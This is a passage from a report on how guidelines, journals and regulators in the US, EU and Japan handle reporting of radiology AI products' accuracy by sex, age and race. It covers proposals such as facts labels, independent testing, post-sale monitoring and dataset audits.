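*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most demanding recommendations, known as STANDING Together. Dataset compilers should list the groups in the data, point out any that are missing, and give the share of patients recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Researchers who test AI on the data should choose in advance the groups that might fare worse, report performance for each with a measure of uncertainty, and then look for performance gaps in other groups. If there are no data on a group, they should explain why. However, Alderman and colleagues intend their 29 recommendations as prompts for inquiry rather than a checklist, and leave funders and regulators to decide whether to make them compulsory.

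Two other guidelines are less relevant to the Osaka studies. CONSORT-AI, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, is for randomised trials. It adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist, covering matters such as the software's version, input data and errors, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The general checklist already includes a table of patients' characteristics and the results of any subgroup analyses. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), by 117 experts from 50 countries, is a guide to designing, testing and monitoring healthcare AI. Salih and colleagues used its six principles, which include fairness, to judge American device summaries.

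| Guideline | Written for | Describe patients by group | Give results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Models that estimate the chance of disease | Yes | Yes, for "key" subgroups |
| STARD-AI | Tests of diagnostic accuracy | Yes | Only if the authors checked for bias |
| STANDING Together | Health datasets and the AI that uses them | Yes, including unknowns | Yes, for groups chosen in advance |
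| CONSORT and CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Yes | Only if the authors ran a subgroup analysis |

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes TRIPOD+AI, FUTURE-AI and STANDING Together as treating fairness with "caution and minimal specificity". It says this is because researchers do not yet fully understand the many competing measures of fairness. That makes it hard to decide whether a product is fair, but authors can still tabulate each group's ill and healthy patients and how many of each the product flagged, so that readers can apply whichever measure they prefer. None of the four guidelines in the table spells out that format.

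### Whether journals and authors follow them

Journals could make these recommendations binding, but few had done so when researchers last counted. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* cites a 2023 survey in which two of 117 radiology journals included an AI reporting guideline. That survey came before TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, so the number may have risen. Only one of the endocrinology journals required such a guideline, although most had a policy on authors' use of AI to prepare papers. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* similarly found that 97 of 100 journals mentioned AI in their instructions to authors, but only one endorsed an AI reporting guideline.

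Reporting appears to be better in trials of AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* guidelines examined 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the items. Only ten of the 65 reported using CONSORT-AI, and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it, so much of this compliance probably reflects trialists' usual habits. High compliance also reveals little about results by group, because a trial with no subgroup analysis has nothing to report under that heading.

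Reviewers who scored studies against TRIPOD+AI usually found fairness among the weakest areas:

- Of nine studies in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* from breast cancer reports, one fully described its approach to fairness and six did not mention it.
- None of the seven studies in *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* described known health inequalities between groups.
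- The 13 studies in *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* of chronic lung disease reported 54% of the items on average, and fairness was one of the main gaps.

These are small reviews of research models, and they do not show that authors ignore the guideline. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities*, median adherence was 53%, but every study reviewed was submitted before TRIPOD+AI existed. Scorers also read the items differently. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* gives a score of 0% for the item on subgroups, but its reviewers used that item to judge whether authors had reported how stable the model's performance was. According to *AID-RT*, a paper on documenting radiotherapy AI, six researchers who scored the same ten articles with the older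 TRIPOD and a related tool agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

A before-and-after comparison is a better test of a guideline's effect. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedic surgery from before the guideline with 308 from the 18 months after it. The share that gave both the number of patients and the number with the outcome rose from 33% to 40%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). No abstract in either period met all four criteria. The TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts has no item on subgroups, so this comparison cannot show whether subgroup reporting improved in the full papers.

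More guidelines would probably not help much. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on medical AI, 88% of them aimed at research rather than clinical use. Researchers already have clear advice to publish results by group, but editors don't send papers back when those results are missing.

### American rules

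In guidance from 2014 on sex and from 2017 on age, race and ethnicity, the FDA advises but does not require makers to analyse and report the results of device studies separately for these groups. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued joint advisory principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that users should have clear information about a product, including how well it performs in appropriate subgroups. Salih and colleagues took these principles as the starting point for their audit.

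In January 2025 the FDA published a draft of more detailed guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Under the draft, a maker's application should describe the test patients by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and report performance both overall and for relevant subgroups. The draft also contains a sample model card, a short standard summary of a product and its test results, which makers could include in the public device summary. FDA guidance does not bind makers even in its final form, but a reviewer who finds no results by group can ask for them before clearing the device. The public sees those results only if the maker puts them in the public summary.

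A separate law, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires sponsors of certain drug and device studies to submit diversity action plans with enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The requirement depends on final guidance from the FDA. The agency published a draft in June 2024, then removed it from its website in January 2025 after President Trump ordered federal agencies to end diversity programmes. It restored the page the following month under a court order. Even if fully in force, the law would have little effect on radiology AI, because makers usually test these products on stored scans and do not enrol patients. A maker could also meet the enrolment goals without publishing any results by group.

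The closest American equivalent to a compulsory label was a health department rule for makers of certified electronic health-record software. Starting in January 2025, they had to show users certain facts about the predictive AI they supplied with it, including how well the data represented different demographic groups and whether the predictions were fair. For some items, including the fairness of predictions on outside data, the maker could state that no information was available. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on software companies. The rule covered AI that came with the record system, but hospitals often buy radiology products separately.

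### European and Japanese rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to have clinical evidence appropriate to a device's intended patients. They have to publish a summary of that evidence only for implants and class III devices, the highest-risk class. Most imaging AI is in class IIa or IIb, so its makers don't have to share the evidence with anyone except the notified body.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring makers to report results by group. It classes medical AI as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. The maker must then use sufficiently representative data, examine the data for possible biases, and record in its technical documentation how accurate the system is for "specific persons or groups of persons". The product's instructions must also include performance for such groups "when appropriate", so a hospital that buys the product would often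 receive results by group. However, the Act does not require the maker to publish these results in a journal, and makers and regulators may disagree about when including them in the instructions is appropriate.

Checking a medical AI system for racial bias can require data on ethnicity and health, which EU law treats as sensitive and the system's maker would normally have to avoid. The AI Act allows makers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including artificial data, would be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This removes one legal obstacle, but makers will still lack ethnicity data where hospitals never collected it.

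Europe has also delayed these requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. For now, the Act does not require a European maker of radiology AI to measure its product's accuracy for each group.

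Package inserts are compulsory in Japan, but none of the 20 that Kikuchi and colleagues read gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Twelve of the products were tested with doctors reading scans with the software's help, and 11 of those 12 inserts gave the doctors' level of experience. Makers can evidently include this kind of detail when they consider it relevant. Kikuchi and colleagues recommend making demographic details and results by group compulsory.

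### The Osaka review's four recommendations

Walston and colleagues want authors to provide demographic data even when they expect no difference between groups. For sex and age, this takes a few lines in a table. Read literally, though, their recommendation covers only who was in the study, and most of the studies in the review that gave the number of men and women did not report results for each sex. To be useful, the table also has to give the product's results for each group.

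Another recommendation is to encourage publishing studies that test products already on sale, even if the maker pays. Walston and colleagues argue that leading journals prefer novel research, so researchers who check an existing product may have to pay to publish in an open-access journal. Many hospitals cannot afford that, but manufacturers and advocacy groups can. This is the most expensive of the four recommendations, because somebody has to collect scans, establish the correct diagnoses and write up the results. It would also do little by itself. If new studies reported results by group as rarely as the old ones, 100 more would add only about 15 with such results.

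Companies that fund tests of their own products can also choose not to publish bad results. Registering each study in advance would make an unpublished result easier to notice. Funders and journals could also require results by demographic group, but they would have to check that researchers reported them. The NIH has such a requirement for studies of people, but in an earlier audit, fewer than half of the NIH-funded eye studies reported race.

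When a hospital's records lack demographic data, Walston and colleagues suggest also running the product on a benchmark set of patients whose sex, age and race are known. They calculate that a tuberculosis benchmark would need about 140 ill patients of each sex. Many teams can use the same benchmark, and running several products on the same scans allows a fair comparison between them. A team that already has a software licence would need little more than permission and computer time.

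The main weakness of this approach is that patients in the benchmark may not resemble the hospital's own. They may have more advanced disease or have been scanned on newer machines, and the size of a gap can change from one dataset to another, as it did for the research model CheXzero. A difference between men and women in a benchmark from Boston is a reason to look for one in Osaka, but it does not prove that one exists there. Walston and colleagues call it a hypothesis that such differences reveal gaps in a product's training data.

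Public benchmarks have two further problems. The maker may have trained its product on the same images, so the test would not be external and the results would look too good. Outsiders often cannot check this, because makers rarely disclose their training data in full. The labels may also be wrong, as two radiologists found when they reviewed samples from two widely used chest X-ray collections. A benchmark for sensitivity by group needs diagnoses from a laboratory test or follow-up, so building one costs much more than downloading an existing collection.

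As an alternative, Walston and colleagues propose publishing what is known in a standard format and labelling the rest as unknown. This takes almost no extra work and makes the other figures easier to judge. Suppose a paper gives a result for 60 Black patients, and the race of another 300 patients is unknown. The 300 could include more than 60 Black patients, and those patients could be more or less ill than the 60 in the table. A reader who sees the number of unknowns will treat the result with suitable caution, but still won't know how the product performed in those patients' groups.

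The last recommendation is to use keywords that help readers find studies of commercial products, such as the name of the product or its maker. Without such keywords, the Osaka researchers had to include a long list of company names in their search. Adding keywords costs nothing and would help anyone combining studies, but it would not supply results that authors left out, and older papers would stay hard to find.

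Walston and colleagues suggest the phrase "FDA approved", but the FDA *clears* most radiology AI, and a search for one word can miss papers that use the other. Authors should also give the software's version, which the review of 65 AI trials found was often missing. An update can change a product's accuracy, so it may be wrong to average results from different versions.

### Standard labels

Walston and colleagues also support a "facts label" for AI products, like the nutrition panel on packaged food. Each maker would fill in the same fields in the same order, so a hospital could compare two products in minutes. A blank next to "sensitivity in women" would be obvious, but a reader might never notice the same omission in a ten-page paper. Fixed numerical fields also leave less room for disagreement than the checklists that reviewers struggle to score consistently.

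Versions of this idea already exist. The FDA's sample model card and the American rule on health-record software are both forms of label, and *AID-RT* proposes a model card designed for radiotherapy. It argues for a separate document because TRIPOD+AI and similar checklists are meant for research papers, not for guiding routine use in a hospital. Walston and colleagues offer no evidence that labels change which products hospitals buy or how makers test them. A label also depends on someone having done the test. Many makers will write "not available" if they are allowed to, as they were for parts of the health-record rule.

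### Independent testing

An independent laboratory could test products on scans that their makers have never seen, so makers could not train on the benchmark. Walston and colleagues suggest a network of such laboratories, or a partnership between public bodies and companies, to connect hospitals with groups able to evaluate products. They do not describe how either would work or who would pay.

Researchers have already shown, on a smaller scale, that outsiders can compare rival tuberculosis products and find which groups they serve less well. The largest dataset in the Osaka table, with 23,954 patients, comes from a 2021 study in which Qin and colleagues ran five commercial products on the same chest X-rays from Bangladesh. All five did worse in older patients and in people with a history of tuberculosis. But tuberculosis is an unusually easy case, since a sputum test settles the diagnosis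 and international health organisations want to know which product to buy. Most of the 252 products in the Osaka review have no obvious sponsor for such a comparison.

A laboratory also has to keep its test scans secret and replace them from time to time, or makers will learn to do well on those scans. Its results apply to the kinds of patients and scanners in its test set, so a hospital with a different population would still need a local check.

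### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring means that a hospital checks a product's results on its own patients after buying the software. Only this approach measures performance where the product is in use, and it can detect changes over time. Kikuchi and colleagues point out that AI can become less accurate when the patients, the scanning methods or clinical practice change.

Five of the 20 products that Kikuchi and colleagues examined look for signs of Covid-19 pneumonia on CT scans. Japan's regulator approved these five after tests of the software alone, without doctors, on condition that the makers carry out further studies once the products were on sale. The latest package inserts available in June 2025 gave no results by sex, age or ethnicity for any of the five. The makers may have sent such results to the regulator, but hospitals would not find them in the inserts.

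The United States relies partly on reports of problems. The FDA's MAUDE database of these reports is open to the public on the agency's website, although researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) say in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that clinicians cannot read it. Its main limitation is that it collects individual reports of malfunction and injury. Nobody knows how many patients the software handled without a report, so the database cannot be used to calculate the software's sensitivity for any group. A doctor who finds a cancer a year after the software missed it may also not think to report the miss as a device malfunction.

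False alarms are much easier to monitor than missed disease, because healthy patients are plentiful. Within months, a large screening centre could detect a false-alarm gap like the one between the oldest and youngest women in the Emory breast-screening study. At the Emory rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 examinations, a centre that screens 10,000 women a year would see about 84 cancers. Detecting a difference between 80% sensitivity in one half of the women and 70% in the other would take nearly 590 cancers, or about seven years. By then the maker would probably have updated the software several times. Hospitals would have to pool their counts and follow up patients whom the software had cleared, to find the disease it missed.

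*Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (2026), a review of ways to audit and monitor AI for bias, recommends continuous monitoring under national and institutional oversight. It acknowledges that its recommendations still need testing in real healthcare settings.

### Auditing the training data

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed a tool called G-AUDIT that checks medical datasets for biases before anyone trains a model on them. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes the type of problem it is meant to find. A cancer clinic and a general skin clinic contribute photographs to the same dataset. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often places a ruler beside the tumour to track its growth. A model trained on these photographs can learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer,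 and will then do badly on a photograph from a phone.

G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing) examines how useful each attribute, such as sex or camera type, is for guessing the diagnosis and how easily a model could detect that attribute in the data. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

The developers tested it on one collection of images and one of medical notes. In the images, the greatest risks came from image height and width and the year of collection. In the notes, the clinical specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. This fits the finding from chest X-rays that the angle of the image can matter more than who the patient is.

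G-AUDIT could help makers avoid some performance gaps, but it does little to fill the gap in reporting. It identifies attributes that a model might wrongly rely on, but does not measure how often a finished product is wrong in each group. It also requires the training data, which hospitals and outside researchers usually cannot get. Regulators could ask makers to run it and submit the results.

### A ladder of evidence

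According to the August 2026 *PLOS Digital Health* paper listed under Lunde, which counted three devices with tests of patient outcomes, the way the market works is also to blame. Makers have little financial reason to run large trials, clearance depends on similarity to older devices, and trials at many hospitals are hard to organise. The MIT team behind the paper proposes three phases of evidence, according to AuntMinnie. The last column of the table shows how many ill patients of each sex a study of the minimum size would include if 10% of patients had the disease and half were women.

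| Phase | Proposed evidence | Ill patients of each sex |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before clearance | Tests on stored data from varied sources, with compulsory demographic reporting | No minimum size |
| 1, around clearance | A study that follows at least 500 patients in ordinary care | 25 |
| 2, after clearance | A trial of health outcomes in at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with subgroup analyses planned in advance | 100 |

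Neither minimum is large enough to compare the sexes reliably. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 95% from one of 85% takes about 140 ill patients of each sex, and distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 290. Detecting differences in outcomes such as death would usually take more. Phase 0 is the most useful part of the proposal for reporting by group, because stored scans are the cheapest way to reach large numbers of patients. The proposal would be stronger if it set a minimum number of ill patients in each group instead of a total.

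Nobody has tried the full ladder, and it would be expensive. Of the registered trials the team found, 73.5% had fewer than 500 patients. The FDA's list has 335 devices for 2025, so one phase 2 trial for each would take at least 670,000 patients. A regulator would probably have to reserve the last phase for products whose errors do the most harm.

Other parts of the proposal need no new trials. The team suggests that journals enforce CONSORT-AI and that insurers pay for proven benefit rather than regulatory status. It also advises hospitals to ask sellers for a trial's registration number and main outcome, whether the test patients resemble their own, and whom the trial excluded. The team adds that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women, but this was one of only three trials it found. A hospital could also ask for results by sex and age, and refuse to buy without them. If large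 hospital groups did this, it could have more effect than another guideline.

### Reasons for disclosing less

Makers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because details of the training data can help a competitor. American law also prevents the FDA from releasing trade secrets or confidential commercial information from an application. Alderman and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with commercial interests, but answer that a maker can publish a summary of its data without sharing the data. Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding results, because a competitor learns nothing about how a product works from its sensitivity in women.

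A better objection is that extra testing would be a burden. Small companies make many of these products, and requiring 140 ill patients in every group could keep some useful software off the market. Regulators also want to approve products quickly. Kikuchi and colleagues write that Japan's system puts efficiency first, possibly at the expense of public disclosure. But the burden argument applies to collecting data from new patients and hardly at all to publishing existing data. A company that has already run a test and recorded its patients' sex and age can break down the results in an afternoon.

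People may misread results from small samples. If a product finds nine of the 12 ill patients in a group, its sensitivity there is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%. A newspaper or a competitor may repeat the 75% and leave out the interval. Makers can limit this risk by printing intervals next to every figure and stating when a group is too small for a conclusion.

Voluntary disclosure also penalises the companies that disclose. The full table in the Emory breast-screening study shows that Lunit's product missed more cancers in Black women than in White women. A competitor that has published only an overall score may have a larger gap, but buyers can't see it. A cautious company therefore has a reason to wait for others to disclose first. A rule that applied to every maker at the same time would remove that reason.
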